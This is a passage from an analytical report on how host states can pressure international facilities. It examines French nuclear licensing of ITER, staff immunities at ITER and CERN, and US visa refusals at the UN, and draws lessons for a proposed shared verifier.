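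ITER could challenge such an order in arbitration, but neither the agreement nor its annex suspends the order in the meantime. French officials may also take their own samples and run their own tests on the installations, so they need not rely on ITER's measurements.

### Europe's veto and the host's obligations

The other members cannot use their votes to loosen French safety law. ITER's Council normally seeks consensus and, if that fails, votes, with each member's vote weighted by its contribution. Under Article 6(9), however, any decision on a matter related to Article 14 needs the agreement of the Host Party, Euratom. If the six other members wanted to tell the Director-General to resist a French demand for thicker shielding, Euratom could block them. France has to win over its European partners before it can rely on this veto, and Euratom cannot use it to force a decision through.

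In return, the host side gave up its freedom to leave. Under Article 26, every party except the Host Party has been free to withdraw since October 2017, when the agreement had been in force for ten years. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction. The treaty runs for 35 years, and under Article 21 the headquarters agreement lasts as long. France has no separate right to end the headquarters agreement, whereas Switzerland can end its agreement with CERN.

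This protection expires with the treaty in October 2042, and the last five years are for shutting the machine down. *Machine Assembly ITER Core*, a presentation of the assembly plan, shows that assembly will set the pace of the whole project until 2033. That would leave roughly four years for experiments unless the members extend the treaty. Extensions are limited to ten years in total and require a unanimous Council decision by October 2036. Euratom cannot withdraw from the treaty, but it could refuse to extend it, as could any other member.

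When ITER stops operating, it will hand over to France the reactor and a fund for dismantling it, and France must then report regularly to the members on the work. The annex sets out who pays if the fund proves too small. ITER pays for increases that come from changes to its own design, programme or schedule, or from new international standards. France pays for increases that come from a change in French law that goes beyond those standards. This gives France a financial incentive not to make its dismantling rules stricter than the international ones, and the construction rules contain no similar incentive.

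### The hold point of 2022

The most serious test of French authority over ITER so far concerned a hold point, a stage that construction may not pass until the nuclear regulator agrees. The regulator, ASN, set this one in a resolution of 12 November 2013. It covers the start of assembly of the tokamak (the ring-shaped reactor) inside the cryostat (the large vacuum container that surrounds it). Perrier (2022), then ITER's head of safety and quality, explained in *The next step in ITER licensing* that ITER therefore could not weld the first two of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors together in the assembly pit, a step it considered irreversible.

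The hold point goes back to 2014, when ASN let ITER pour the part of the concrete slab that supports the tokamak before the machine's design was final. In exchange, ASN wanted proof, before any equipment went in, that the load would not be too great for the slab. The reinforced slab, which supports the whole reactor complex, is 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick, and rests on bearings that absorb earthquakes.

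On 1 February 2021, ITER asked ASN for permission to start assembly, which gave ASN a year to decide. ASN refused a week before the deadline, in a three-page letter from its president to ITER's Director-General, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022). Its objections fell into three connected groups.

The first group concerned radiation. ITER planned to produce more neutrons over the machine's life than the maximum used to size the installation. Its maps of radiation levels did not properly account for metal becoming steadily more radioactive under neutron bombardment, so they did not show that workers would be safe, including those in rooms next to the nuclear buildings. ITER had also reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

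The next issue was the weight the slab would have to carry. ITER had not finished designing the heavy shielding, and the load would increase if the radiation maps showed that workers needed more of it. ITER's structural model left out both recent changes in the masses and the damage already visible on the site, where the slab had come away from some of its earthquake bearings. It also did not cover the most severe earthquake that ASN wanted considered, or certain combinations of loads, such as heat together with the pressure from a complete release of the machine's helium.

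ASN's last objection was that the first two vessel sectors had arrived with the wrong dimensions, so it could not be sure that ITER's planned methods of welding and checking the joints would work.

ASN told ITER not to do anything to the faulty sectors that would be hard to reverse. It recommended a thorough design review, with outside contributors, before ITER applied again with a final design. ASN also wrote that it might be difficult both to limit workers' exposure and to keep the load within what the structure could bear. If so, ITER would have to explain how the conflict would affect the way it ran the machine.

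ITER played down the refusal. ASN's letter had asked for a finished design and an entirely new file, but Perrier wrote that ASN had requested "some further clarifications" and called hold points a customary part of nuclear regulation. ITER hoped to answer within months, by the end of April according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*, and to keep to its schedule.

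### Faulty parts, not the regulator, stopped the work

Perrier also wrote that the refusal had not affected the assembly schedule "to date", which was probably true. The hold point prevented welding, but ITER could still prepare sectors and lower them into the pit. It lowered the first in May 2022 but had nothing to weld it to, because the second was months from being ready.

Late in 2022, ITER announced a further delay, this time because of defects in its components. Each D-shaped sector of the vessel consists of four segments welded together, and that welding had distorted the edges. The distortions were small but could have kept the automatic welding tools from reaching the joints between sectors or working properly along them. Corrosion had also cracked the cooling pipes on some of the thermal shields, the silver-coated panels that help to keep the magnets at 4 kelvin (minus 269°C).

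In its report on 2023, ASN recorded that these two faults had stopped work on the tokamak. ITER lifted the first sector back out of the pit that year. Its contractors repaired the edges by building them up with weld metal and machining them to shape. Other panels went to India for new piping or were remade. ITER resumed installing sectors in April 2025 and had three in the pit by the end of that year.

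The refusal can therefore account for a few months of delay at most, between the time in 2022 when ITER might have been ready to weld and the announcement of the defects. Other causes were already delaying the project before then. ITER had given up its target of a first plasma in 2025 by the time ASN published its report on 2021, and the revised schedule was to take account of the pandemic. Becoulet's slides on why ITER then replaced the schedule altogether list late deliveries, such as that of the vacuum vessel, among the reasons. The refusal may even have saved time, because it kept ITER from joining misshapen sectors that it would later have had to cut apart.

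The regulator did influence the new plan, but more slowly. ITER had found it hard to prove that the machine would be safe for its whole life, because it needs results from the early experiments to predict conditions in the later ones. It now proposes to demonstrate safety in stages, and the plan described in ASN's report on 2023 adds another hold point after the first fusion experiments at reduced power. ASN did not object to the method but warned of a "significant industrial risk". ITER could build the machine, run the first stage and then be unable to show that the next is safe.

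### Where the hold point stands now

The hold point is still in force, according to ASNR's report on 2025. ITER sent the first files for a new request that year, and ASNR began to examine them. ASNR found the exchanges more open than before but still criticised ITER for poor traceability and for paying too little attention to the combined effect of its many design changes. ITER planned to submit the formal application in 2026, with a request to amend the 2013 resolution to fit the new programme.

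The lack of permission has caused little delay so far, because ITER has had plenty of other work. According to the ITER Organization, it installed the sixth sector module in 2026 and expects to position the last in 2027. Much work remains in the pit before welding can start. If the new review also takes a year, the regulator would decide at about the time the last module is in place. A second refusal could then leave ITER with a complete ring of modules that it may not weld, and the regulator would clearly be responsible for the delay.

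### The exemption of April 2026

One regulatory burden has since become lighter. French law had classed the vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category designed for fission reactors, whose vessels hold hot water at high pressure. ITER's vessel has cooling water between its double walls, but the water pressure is a minor load, and the largest forces come from the machine's magnetic fields.

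ITER asked the environment ministry's risk-prevention directorate for an exemption in March 2025, and the directorate passed the request to ASNR in June. ASNR asked its own experts to compare the loads from pressure with the other loads, and they delivered ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025). ASNR (2026) granted the exemption on 14 April 2026.

The vessel remains under nuclear supervision because it is the first barrier containing radioactive material. The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) explains that ITER must now propose new technical criteria and monitoring arrangements to ASNR. These may include the largest defect allowed in a weld. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ITER's Council expects to save money and time. The exemption does not lift the hold point, which is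 based on the 2013 resolution.

The members could have faced quite different rules elsewhere. Britain regulates fusion machines like any other non-nuclear use of radioactive material, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). Under a clause like Article 14, partners who choose a site also choose its regulator and its laws, and the host can later change those laws without asking them.

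### Was there a political motive?

Nothing in the public record suggests that France used the hold point to pressure ITER or its members. ASN's objections were specific, and ITER acknowledged the faulty dimensions and began supplying the missing analysis. France asked for nothing in return for permission. ASN had let ITER pour the slab in 2014 and later granted the exemption.

France also had little to gain from a delay, because it helps fund ITER and wants the technology. In November 2026 its research minister announced a ten-year national fusion strategy during a visit to the site, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026).

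ASN put a purely French project, the research reactor Jules Horowitz that the CEA is building at Cadarache, through much the same process as ITER. It inspected the reactor four times in 2023 and was still examining a revised safety report that the CEA had submitted in late 2021. ASN praised the rigour of the organisation there, while at ITER it had found "a lack of safety culture" in the handling of some manufacturing defects. ASN could justify this difference, which might otherwise suggest bias, by pointing to defects that ITER had failed to report.

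This record is weaker evidence of how a host would treat a facility it wanted to obstruct. The first machine of its kind always has unanswered safety questions, so a hostile host would not need to invent any. It could insist on answers to all of them and reply slowly. Each of its letters might be technically correct, and an arbitrator would have trouble telling obstruction from caution. The procedure gives ITER some protection. ASN announced the hold point eight years before the refusal, had a year to decide and gave its reasons in writing. This would make a sudden change of attitude easier to notice, but the procedure comes from French law and practice, and the headquarters agreement does not guarantee it.

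### Permits without delay

Under ITER's agreements, the Director-General must obtain the permits, "where necessary in conjunction with the Host State". The host's side must support the licensing process, either at its own expense or at cost. Neither the ITER Agreement nor the headquarters agreement sets a time limit for the French authorities. France accepted a stricter duty in a recent agreement with the European Space Agency, which requires it to issue permits free of charge and without delay.

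In February 2022, ITER applied for a routine permit to draw water and discharge non-radioactive effluent during construction. ASN replied that it needed more information before it could begin examining the application. ASNR was still reviewing a new application in 2025, and the review led ITER to ask for a change to the installation's legal boundary. That change required a government decree, and ASNR gave its opinion on the decree in *Avis no 2026-AV-021* (2026), four years after the first application.

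Some of that time was due to ITER's incomplete file, which a promise to act without delay would not have fixed. But the promise would have given ITER grounds to complain about slowness without having to prove that the regulator was wrong on the science. A host can make that promise more easily to a space agency than to the operator of a reactor containing tritium. A data centre contains no tritium, so the members of a shared verifier could reasonably ask its host for the same promise.

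## Whom do staff immunities protect, and from what?

French officials may enter ITER's site only on agreed terms, but the people who work there live off the site, under ordinary French law. A host state that wanted to put pressure on an international laboratory could turn its scientists back at the border, arrest them at home, or let a court summon them over decisions made at work. The treaties restrict these powers to an extent that depends on a person's rank.

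### Ranks and exceptions

Under ITER's headquarters agreement, which the Sénat printed in full, the Director-General and the principal deputy have the status of heads of diplomatic missions. French police may not arrest them, and French criminal courts may not try them, even for private acts. Other staff have protection only in connection with their work.

| Person at ITER | Arrest by French police | Court cases over official acts | Who can waive immunity |
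|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General, principal deputy | Barred | Immune | ITER Council |
| Member's representative | Barred on duty and on the way to and from meetings | Immune | That member |
| Staff member | Not mentioned | Immune | ITER Council |
| Expert on an ITER mission | Not mentioned | Immune as far as the work requires | ITER Council |
| Visiting researcher | Not mentioned | No immunity named | No waiver needed |

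The official papers of representatives, staff and experts are inviolable. In an international crisis, staff and their families get the same help returning home as diplomats, which would matter if their own state and the host became enemies.

CERN's ranks in Switzerland are similar. The Swiss Federal Council's agreement with CERN, *Abkommen zwischen dem Schweizerischen Bundesrat und der Europäischen Organisation für Kernphysikalische Forschung* (1955), gives the Director-General and certain senior officials the same privileges as senior staff of other international organisations. CERN's Council chooses the categories of senior official, but the Swiss government must approve them. The term "representative" also covers a delegation's advisers, technical experts and secretaries, so they too are immune from arrest while on duty.

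Visiting scientists at CERN far outnumber the staff, but their position is less clear. CERN (2017) counted about 3,200 employees and 13,000 "associated personnel", a category that includes scientists from other institutions who run experiments at CERN. The 2004 *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* covers all "members of personnel" as CERN's staff rules define them, which may include visiting scientists. However, neither Switzerland nor France had joined the Protocol by 2007, according to the CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities*. The Swiss agreement grants immunity to "officials" and "experts" but does not specify whether visiting scientists belong to either group.

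Functional immunity usually does not cover driving. Both the ITER agreement and CERN's 2004 Protocol exclude traffic offences and damage that people cause with their own vehicles. Without this exception, a scientist who knocked down a cyclist on the way to the laboratory could claim immunity by arguing that the journey was part of the job. The Swiss agreement of 1955 has no such exception, but CERN tells its personnel in *Privileges and immunities* that traffic laws apply to them whatever their grade, and that they should pay their speeding fines.

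States also owe fewer protections to their own nationals. Under the 2004 Protocol, a state need not protect representatives from arrest or give a Director-General diplomatic status if they are its own citizens or permanent residents. Officials who are its citizens still have immunity for official acts. ITER's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, which six of the seven members signed in 2006, has similar limits and lets a state call up its own nationals for military service. The headquarters agreement with France refers to that agreement but does not repeat its limits.

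### Getting into the country

Switzerland must make it easy for the representatives of CERN's members to enter, stay and leave, whatever its relations with their states. It has the same duty towards CERN's staff and anyone CERN invites in an official capacity, whatever their nationality. All of them are exempt from the rules that the immigration police use to limit foreigners' entry and monitor their stay. Switzerland therefore could not lawfully exclude a delegate merely because it had broken off relations with the delegate's government, and would have to rely on its security reservation instead.

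France exempts representatives to ITER and their spouses from immigration restrictions. ITER's staff need neither a work permit nor a residence permit if they hold a special identity card from the French authorities. The headquarters agreement sets no deadline for issuing the card and lists no grounds for refusing it. A slow office could therefore delay an appointment without anyone in the French government refusing it. ITER could object that France owes its staff the usual exemptions and take the dispute to arbitration, but by then the candidate might have found another job.

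Visiting researchers get the same exemption from permits when they work in ITER's service, and France must do its best to help them enter and leave. However, the agreement gives them no protection in the courts.

An entry clause binds only the states that accept it. CERN's legal counsel, Gröniger-Voss, told the CERN Bulletin that before the 2004 Protocol, colleagues would call her after officials stopped them at border posts on the way to CERN's suppliers. Even an express duty may not secure entry, since the United States has refused visas to people travelling to the United Nations despite a similar obligation.

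### Who can lift an immunity

A staff member's immunity belongs to the organisation, so the staff member cannot insist on keeping it. At CERN, the Director-General can waive it. Under CERN's agreement with the Swiss Federal Council, the Director-General must do so after finding that the immunity would obstruct justice and that waiving it would not harm CERN's interests. If the Director-General is the suspect, CERN's Council decides.

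Gröniger-Voss said in 2007 that CERN would consider any such request in a criminal case "solely from the perspective of the Organization's interest". She did not mention the other half of the treaty's test, the obstruction of justice, so a prosecutor should expect CERN to put its own interest first.

Under Article 6(8) of the ITER Agreement, the ITER Council can waive the immunity of the organisation, its head or its staff only by a unanimous decision. Any of the seven members, including the suspect's own government, can therefore block a waiver. The Council is obliged to waive immunity only if it considers the waiver compatible with the interests of ITER and its members, and a government that wanted to shield its citizen could deny that it is.

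Each member decides whether to waive the immunity of its own representatives, and has a duty to do so only when it judges that justice requires it. A government that had sent a spy would be unlikely to reach that judgement.

### A suspected spy

Suppose a shared verifier stood in France under ITER's rules, and the French police suspected a scientist from a rival state of copying another member's secret files. If the scientist were on the staff, the police would need the Director-General's consent to enter the verifier and make an arrest. They could arrest the scientist at home, because staff have no express immunity from arrest. But they could not seize any official papers they found there, and these might be the only evidence.

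The defence would argue that handling the files was part of the scientist's job, and the prosecution would reply that passing them to a foreign government was not. The headquarters agreement does not specify who decides whether an act was official, although France or the verifier could take the question to arbitration. France could also ask for a waiver, which the scientist's government could veto. Under CERN's rules, the Director-General could grant one the same day, but one person would then face pressure from both governments.

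A visiting researcher with a university post at home would be much easier to prosecute. The police could arrest the researcher outside the site, search the researcher's flat and bring the case to court without asking for a waiver. They would still have no right to enter the verifier's premises or take its documents. The verifier would have a general duty to cooperate with the French judicial authorities, but its management would probably decide which records to hand over.

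If the suspect were a state representative attending a Council meeting, the police could not arrest the representative or seize the luggage carrying the files out unless the representative's own government waived the immunity. France could protest and ask that government to send someone else. The members of a verifier would therefore be wise to keep representatives away from the machines and the stored data, since the host has the least power to act against them.

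### The arrest of Adlène Hicheur

French police arrested Adlène Hicheur, a physicist who worked at CERN, on 8 October 2009 on suspicion of links with al-Qaeda's North African branch (Dacey 2012, *Physicist convicted of terrorism leaves prison*). Hicheur, a French-Algerian postdoctoral researcher at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had analysed data for one of the Large Hadron Collider's experiments since 2003. In a statement quoted in Swissinfo's *Terror suspect connected to Cern project*, CERN stressed that he was "not a CERN employee" and that his contract was with an outside institute.

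Police arrested him in his home town of Vienne, France, according to Physics Today's *Physicist still in French prison after two years* (2011). They suspected him of planning attacks on military targets and an oil refinery. Swiss authorities also investigated him but closed their case in autumn 2010 after finding no evidence of wrongdoing. France held him without charge for almost two and a half years, which Dacey described as the maximum under its anti-terrorism laws.

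In May 2012 a French court found him guilty of taking part in a conspiracy to prepare an act of terrorism. The case centred on emails in which he appeared to offer between 5,000 and 8,000 euros to a contact with alleged links to the group. His former supervisor, Jean-Pierre Lees, objected that investigators had examined all of Hicheur's bank accounts without finding proof of a payment. Dacey gave the sentence as four years, but his earlier report, *Particle physicist sentenced for terror plot* (2012), gave it as five. Hicheur left prison less than two weeks after the verdict because he had already served so much time.

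A staff post at CERN would probably not have protected him. The emails had nothing to do with physics, so functional immunity would not have covered them, and the police did not need to enter CERN to find him. The length of his detention is more worrying for a verifier, because a host could remove a specialist for more than two years before any trial, on suspicion of something unrelated to the laboratory. There is no sign that France wanted anything from CERN, but such an arrest could badly weaken a verifier that depended on a few experts, even if the host acted in good faith.

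### Pressure from home

Functional immunity also applies against a scientist's own government. An Indian engineer at ITER who goes home on leave remains immune in Indian courts for ITER work, because India is a party to ITER's privileges agreement. The United States is not a party, so an American engineer has only the ITER Agreement's general promise of "such privileges and immunities as are necessary".

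But a government can put pressure on a citizen without going to court, by threatening the person's career or family. Members must not try to influence ITER's staff, but the treaty sets no penalty for doing so, and the pressure is easy to hide. ITER's recruitment practices make its staff more dependent on their governments. Appointments last up to five years, the distribution of posts takes account of members' contributions, and members second some of the personnel. A seconded engineer may well have to return to an employer that the home government controls.

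The host has the same power over its own citizens, whom its police and intelligence services can also reach easily. Swiss nationals at CERN remain liable for military service unless they are on a limited list that CERN and the government draw up together. If Switzerland mobilised its army, CERN's Director-General could ask for a deferral for those not on the list but could not insist on one.

Hosts also know who works at each laboratory. CERN regularly sends the Swiss foreign ministry a list of its officials and their families, with each person's date of birth, nationality and place of residence, and each official's grade. ITER gives France a list of its staff and their households at least once a year. Hosts need this information to issue identity cards and apply tax exemptions. At a verifier, the same list would help the host's intelligence service choose whom to approach.

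No immunity can prevent an approach of this kind, so a verifier would have to make such approaches less useful. The verifier could require employees from at least two rival states to open a file or sign a finding together, so that someone under pressure from one government could not falsify a result alone. The rule would be less effective against spying, because one frightened employee can still pass on what they have seen.

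### Claims against the organisation

Immunity also keeps ordinary claimants out of national courts. CERN's employees take their disputes with it to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, while its contractors go to arbitration under clauses that CERN's Protocol requires. ITER must also make arrangements for staff disputes, but its privileges agreement permits arbitration clauses in other contracts without requiring them.

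People who have no contract are in a weaker position. If ITER injures a neighbour, it must pay compensation to the extent that it is legally liable, but its Council must approve the arrangements unanimously. CERN's Protocol requires a fair and binding procedure for such claims and lets CERN choose which one.

A dispute over the 27-kilometre tunnel for CERN's previous large collider shows how these arrangements can fail. CERN hired a group of five companies to dig the tunnel in 1983. The work ran into difficulties, and in 1986 the group requested arbitration, claiming another 430 million Swiss francs. Under CERN's standard terms, the arbitrators had to decide within three months of the third arbitrator's appointment, unless both sides agreed to an extension. They made their final award in December 1991, more than five years after the request. They gave the group 44.6 million francs plus interest,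 but rejected its claim for the costs of subcontractors, who had no contract with CERN.

The group asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to annul the award. In its December 1992 ruling, *Schiedsgerichtsbarkeit und gerichtliche Immunität einer internationalen Organisation*, the court refused to hear the case because CERN's immunity was absolute. A foreign state can lose its immunity over commercial dealings, but the court held that this exception does not apply to international organisations, because their immunity comes from treaties and they have no territory of their own.

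The court also found that CERN had not waived its immunity by agreeing to arbitration, because it had written the arbitration clause to keep national judges out. If the two sides cannot agree on a presiding arbitrator, the president of the International Labour Organization's tribunal steps in, and both sides give up any right of appeal.

The subcontractors then transferred their claims to the group, which began a second arbitration. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Eiffage S.A., et autres c. Suisse* (2009), the second tribunal decided in 1997 that it had no jurisdiction, because the clause covered only disputes under CERN's own contracts. CERN could choose how to settle the matter, but most of the arbitrators thought a flat refusal would breach its headquarters agreement with Switzerland. In March 1998 CERN refused both a third arbitration and any other procedure.

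The group asked the Swiss foreign ministry to make CERN comply, and the ministry declined two years later. In 2004 the Federal Council also rejected the request, and blamed the group's tactics. The group had already accepted and paid the subcontractors' bills, so it could have claimed the money as its own expense in the first arbitration. Switzerland's highest court found that the group had had access to an independent tribunal. The European Court declared the group's complaint inadmissible in September 2009, 26 years after the contract.

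Ten years earlier, in *Waite and Kennedy*, the same European Court had treated the existence of another remedy as a material factor in deciding whether immunity was acceptable. The tunnel builders had another remedy and won a large sum through it, but no tribunal fully examined what CERN might owe for the subcontracted work. CERN had written the clause, relied on its limits and then declined to offer an alternative. The case is a good example for critics who argue that immunity denies justice, even if the group's own mistakes contributed to the result.

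The usual reply is that a host with the power to force an organisation into court could use that power for its own ends. Gröniger-Voss warned that, without immunities, individual states could refuse work permits to CERN's staff and tax the contributions of other members. This argument is stronger for a verifier than for a physics laboratory. A company close to the host government could sue the verifier over an unpaid bill as a pretext for asking the judge to order the release of documents containing a rival's secrets.

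The tunnel dispute is consistent with both positions. The claimants failed because CERN's arbitration clause was too narrow, and a wider one would have helped them without involving a Swiss judge. A verifier could agree in advance to arbitrate every private claim, including those of subcontractors and neighbours, and let the arbitrators decide whether they have jurisdiction. Iran and the United States accepted a joint tribunal in 1981 despite being rivals. The arbitrators would still need to see some of the verifier's records, so the verifier's members would have to agree beforehand which records a claimant may never obtain.

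## What have host states done with their position?

A host state can put pressure on a facility, or on the states that use it, in six main ways.

| Lever | What the host does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Refuses, delays or limits visas | The United States and the United Nations, 1988 to 2026 |
| Licences | Withholds a permit that the facility needs | France and ITER, 2022 |
| Courts | Hears private claims against the facility or over its land | Chile and the European Southern Observatory, 1990s |
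| Supplies | Cuts or rations electricity, water or data links | CERN's electricity, 2022 |
| Retention | Keeps what the facility produces, such as fuel or data | France and Eurodif after 1979, Russian monitoring stations in 2019 |
| Closure | Expels an organisation or shuts an office | The United States and the PLO's mission, 1988 |

Hosts have not always used their position to extract concessions. For example, France demanded nothing in return when it refused in 2022 to let ITER weld its reactor vessel. Whether a case is an example of host leverage therefore depends on what the host wanted. Which side gave way shows how useful the treaty was.

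Control over entry is the best-documented way host states have used their position, mostly because of the UN headquarters in New York. The UN is a political forum and not a laboratory, but some of its members are hostile to the host state, as some members of a shared verifier would be.

### Visas for the United Nations

American authorities may not impede the travel of members' representatives, UN officials or the UN's guests to the headquarters district under the 1947 Headquarters Agreement between the UN and the United States. This rule applies whatever the relations between the governments concerned. The United States must grant any visas they need free of charge and "as promptly as possible". The New York City Bar Association (2020) set out these duties in a letter urging the US Secretary of State to respect them.

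The American case for refusing visas rests mainly on a sentence that Congress added when it approved the agreement. Under that sentence, nothing in the agreement weakens the right of the United States "to safeguard its own security", or its right to control the entry of foreigners into any territory other than the headquarters district and its surroundings. The government has long read this as permission to keep out anyone it considers a threat. The New York City Bar Association argues that the exception for the district rules out such refusals. The wording gives some support to both readings, because the exception follows the right to control entry and not the right to safeguard security.

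The UN disputes that any such right exists. Switzerland and France wrote their security reservations into their treaties with CERN, whereas the United States put its reservation in its own statute. But the United States referred to that statute in the notes that brought its agreement with the UN into force, so it can argue that the UN accepted the reservation.

In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to address the General Assembly. It cited his support for terrorism. The Assembly voted 151 to 2 that the refusal violated the agreement, and moved its debate to Geneva so he could speak.

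The United States did not reverse its refusal, but the refusal did not silence Arafat. On 14 December he publicly met the conditions that Washington had long set for direct contact with the PLO. *The Arafat Visa Affair* (1989), an editorial comment in a law journal, warned that many people then came to see the refusal as legitimate persuasion, and that other hosts might cite it as a precedent. This sequence is poor evidence that the refusal worked, because the prospect of talks with the United States was itself a strong reason to meet the conditions.

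### Iran's envoy and foreign minister

Iran applied in December 2013 for a visa for Hamid Aboutalebi, its new ambassador to the UN, and learned in February that he would not get it. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (2014) records the discussion that followed in the 19-member committee, which hears complaints about the host.

The American representative told the committee that Aboutalebi had belonged to the group behind the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. By her account, he had admitted entering the embassy afterwards to translate for the hostage-takers. She said it was intolerable that someone involved in depriving diplomats of their protection should have it himself, and denied that the refusal breached the agreement. Iran answered that the agreement did not allow such judgements. The committee's chair promised to keep considering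 the issue, and Iran later appointed someone else.

Iran had little legal recourse because it is not a party to the Headquarters Agreement, and only the UN can demand arbitration from the United States. According to *The Not Very Persuasive International Law Arguments*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, the former UN lawyer Larry Johnson suggested that the UN and the United States had tacitly agreed to avoid disputes over visas. If the United States refuses a visa, the country concerned has to take the matter up itself. The United States would probably lose an arbitration, according to the post, but could decline to take part. ITER's members depend on its Director-General in the same way that Iran depended on the UN.

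The United States has also admitted people and then restricted where they could go. When Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, came to New York in July 2019, he could visit only UN headquarters, Iran's mission and the ambassador's residence. Richardson, an international relations specialist writing for the Lowy Institute, pointed out that this barred Zarif from any UN-related meeting held elsewhere in the city. Other states' diplomats have complained of having to stay within 25 miles of the centre of Manhattan, and some Iranians of having to stay within three miles of their homes. The New York City Bar Association accepted that the agreement does not expressly forbid such limits as long as diplomats can still reach the UN.

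In January 2020 the United States kept Zarif out altogether. Iran applied for his visa on 20 December 2019, the day it was invited to a Security Council meeting on 9 January, so it could hardly have applied sooner. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (2020), the American representative would not discuss the case because visa records are confidential, and advised Iran to apply well in advance.

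The same report includes Russian complaints more relevant to a technical body. Russia said that 18 of its representatives had not received visas for the Assembly's 2019 session, while the United States said it had issued more than 160 to the Russian delegation. The UN's Disarmament Commission had to postpone its organisational meeting because one Russian arms-control official, Konstantin Vorontsov, had no visa. Russia also said that the United States was refusing visas to Russians whom the UN had chosen for its own staff, and called this interference in the Secretary-General's appointments.

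A shared verifier would be exposed to both problems. If its rules required inspectors from two rival states to be present, the host could stop an inspection by delaying one inspector's papers. If the host could also refuse entry to staff, it would have an unofficial veto over recruitment.

Iran, Cuba and Russia all argued in 2020 that it was time for arbitration. The General Assembly had already called for the issues to be resolved within a "reasonable and finite" period, and Iran asked the committee how long that was. The Secretary-General continued to pursue negotiation rather than arbitration.

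### The Palestinian delegation, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States refused or revoked visas for an entire Palestinian delegation of about eighty officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas. It said the Palestinian leadership had not kept its commitments and was undermining the prospects for peace. Security was hard to defend as a reason, since the Palestinian prime minister had visited UN headquarters a month earlier. The decision came shortly before a conference where France, Britain, Canada and others were to recognise a Palestinian state.

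The General Assembly voted 145 to 5, with six abstentions, to let Abbas speak by recorded video, according to UN News' *UN backs Abbas video address after US visa refusal* (2025). This was simpler than moving the session to Geneva. The United States kept Abbas out of the building, but he still gave his speech, and the recognitions of Palestinian statehood, which it seems to have opposed, went ahead.

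The United States again denied visas to the Palestinian delegation in September 2026. According to AP's *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026), the State Department cited Palestinian cases against Israel in international courts and payments to the families of convicted prisoners. Palestinian diplomats already accredited to the UN could still attend. Xinhua's *UN chief regrets U.S. denial of visas to Palestinian officials* (2026) reported that the Assembly again let Abbas take part remotely and that Secretary-General António Guterres urged the United States to meet its obligations. His spokesman said Guterres would continue to engage with the American authorities but did not announce arbitration.

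A day after the Palestinian refusal in 2026, the United States admitted the president and foreign minister of Iran, with which it was at war. The State Department said this was consistent with its "host country obligations", according to Lee's *US approves visas for top Iranian leaders to attend UN high-level meeting* (2026). The United States also limited where the delegation could travel and what it could buy. The previous year it had banned Iranian officials from shopping at wholesale stores such as Costco. AFP's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026) reports that Iranian state media complained that members of the president's delegation, including his communications team, had not received visas.

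The agreement seems to have some force even in wartime, but the United States has applied it unevenly. In May 2026 it had kept the same Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and a Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, away from a Security Council debate on upholding the UN Charter, which China was chairing. Russia called the refusal of Alimov's visa a breach of the host's obligations (Reuters' *Russia says US did not grant visa for official* (2026)). A UN spokesman could not say for certain whether refusals were increasing, but said he was getting questions about them "slightly more frequently" (PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* (2026)).

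In September 2026 Washington also rejected an application from Sudan's de facto head of state, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. His foreign minister spoke in his place and asked the UN to document the incident, according to UN News' *Sudan tells United Nations (UN): No imposed solutions to country’s conflict*.

### A threat that worked

The clearest example of host leverage at the UN involved Palestinian diplomats who were already in New York. In May 2026 the Palestinian ambassador to the UN, Riyad Mansour, was running for a vice-presidency of the General Assembly. On 19 May the State Department told its embassy in Jerusalem to press Palestinian officials to end his candidacy. If they refused, the United States might revoke the visas of the Palestinian delegation.

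The UN announced two days later that Mansour had withdrawn and that Lebanon's ambassador would take his place. NPR's *Palestinians drop bid for a senior U.N. role after U.S. pressure* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that Mansour would not run for the next two years. In the American cable, which reporters obtained, officials warned against giving him a "bully pulpit" and complained that he had accused Israel of genocide. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressures Palestinian UN envoy*, he had already dropped a bid for the Assembly's presidency in February because of American lobbying, and the officials noted in the cable that a vice-president could still chair some sessions.

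Here the host made a specific demand, backed it with a power that only a host has, and got what it wanted. The demand concerned the organisation's internal affairs, since the General Assembly elects its own officers. Aiming the threat at a permanent delegation probably helped. Abbas could send a video in place of his trip, but a recording could not have replaced the daily contact with other diplomats that the delegation would have lost with its visas.

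Smaller hosts have used their control over entry in similar ways. Richardson describes how Nauru, which then recognised Taiwan, refused in 2018 to stamp the diplomatic passports of Chinese officials arriving for a Pacific Islands Forum meeting. It stamped their ordinary passports instead, and the officials still attended. In 2009 Fiji refused a visa to an Australian defence adviser whose work also covered four neighbouring countries.

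### The attempt to close the PLO's mission

The PLO has had observer status at the UN since 1974. In 1987 it ran its mission from an office in Manhattan, outside the headquarters district. That year the US Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which made it illegal to maintain a PLO office anywhere in the country. The President signed it on 22 December, and it was to take effect 90 days later.

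The US Secretary of State had said that closing the mission would violate the Headquarters Agreement, but the Attorney-General concluded that the Act required him to close it regardless of the agreement. In January 1988 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began the procedure in Section 21 of the agreement, which sends unresolved disputes to three arbitrators. The UN and the United States each name one, and those two choose the third. The UN named its arbitrator in February, but the United States did not name one.

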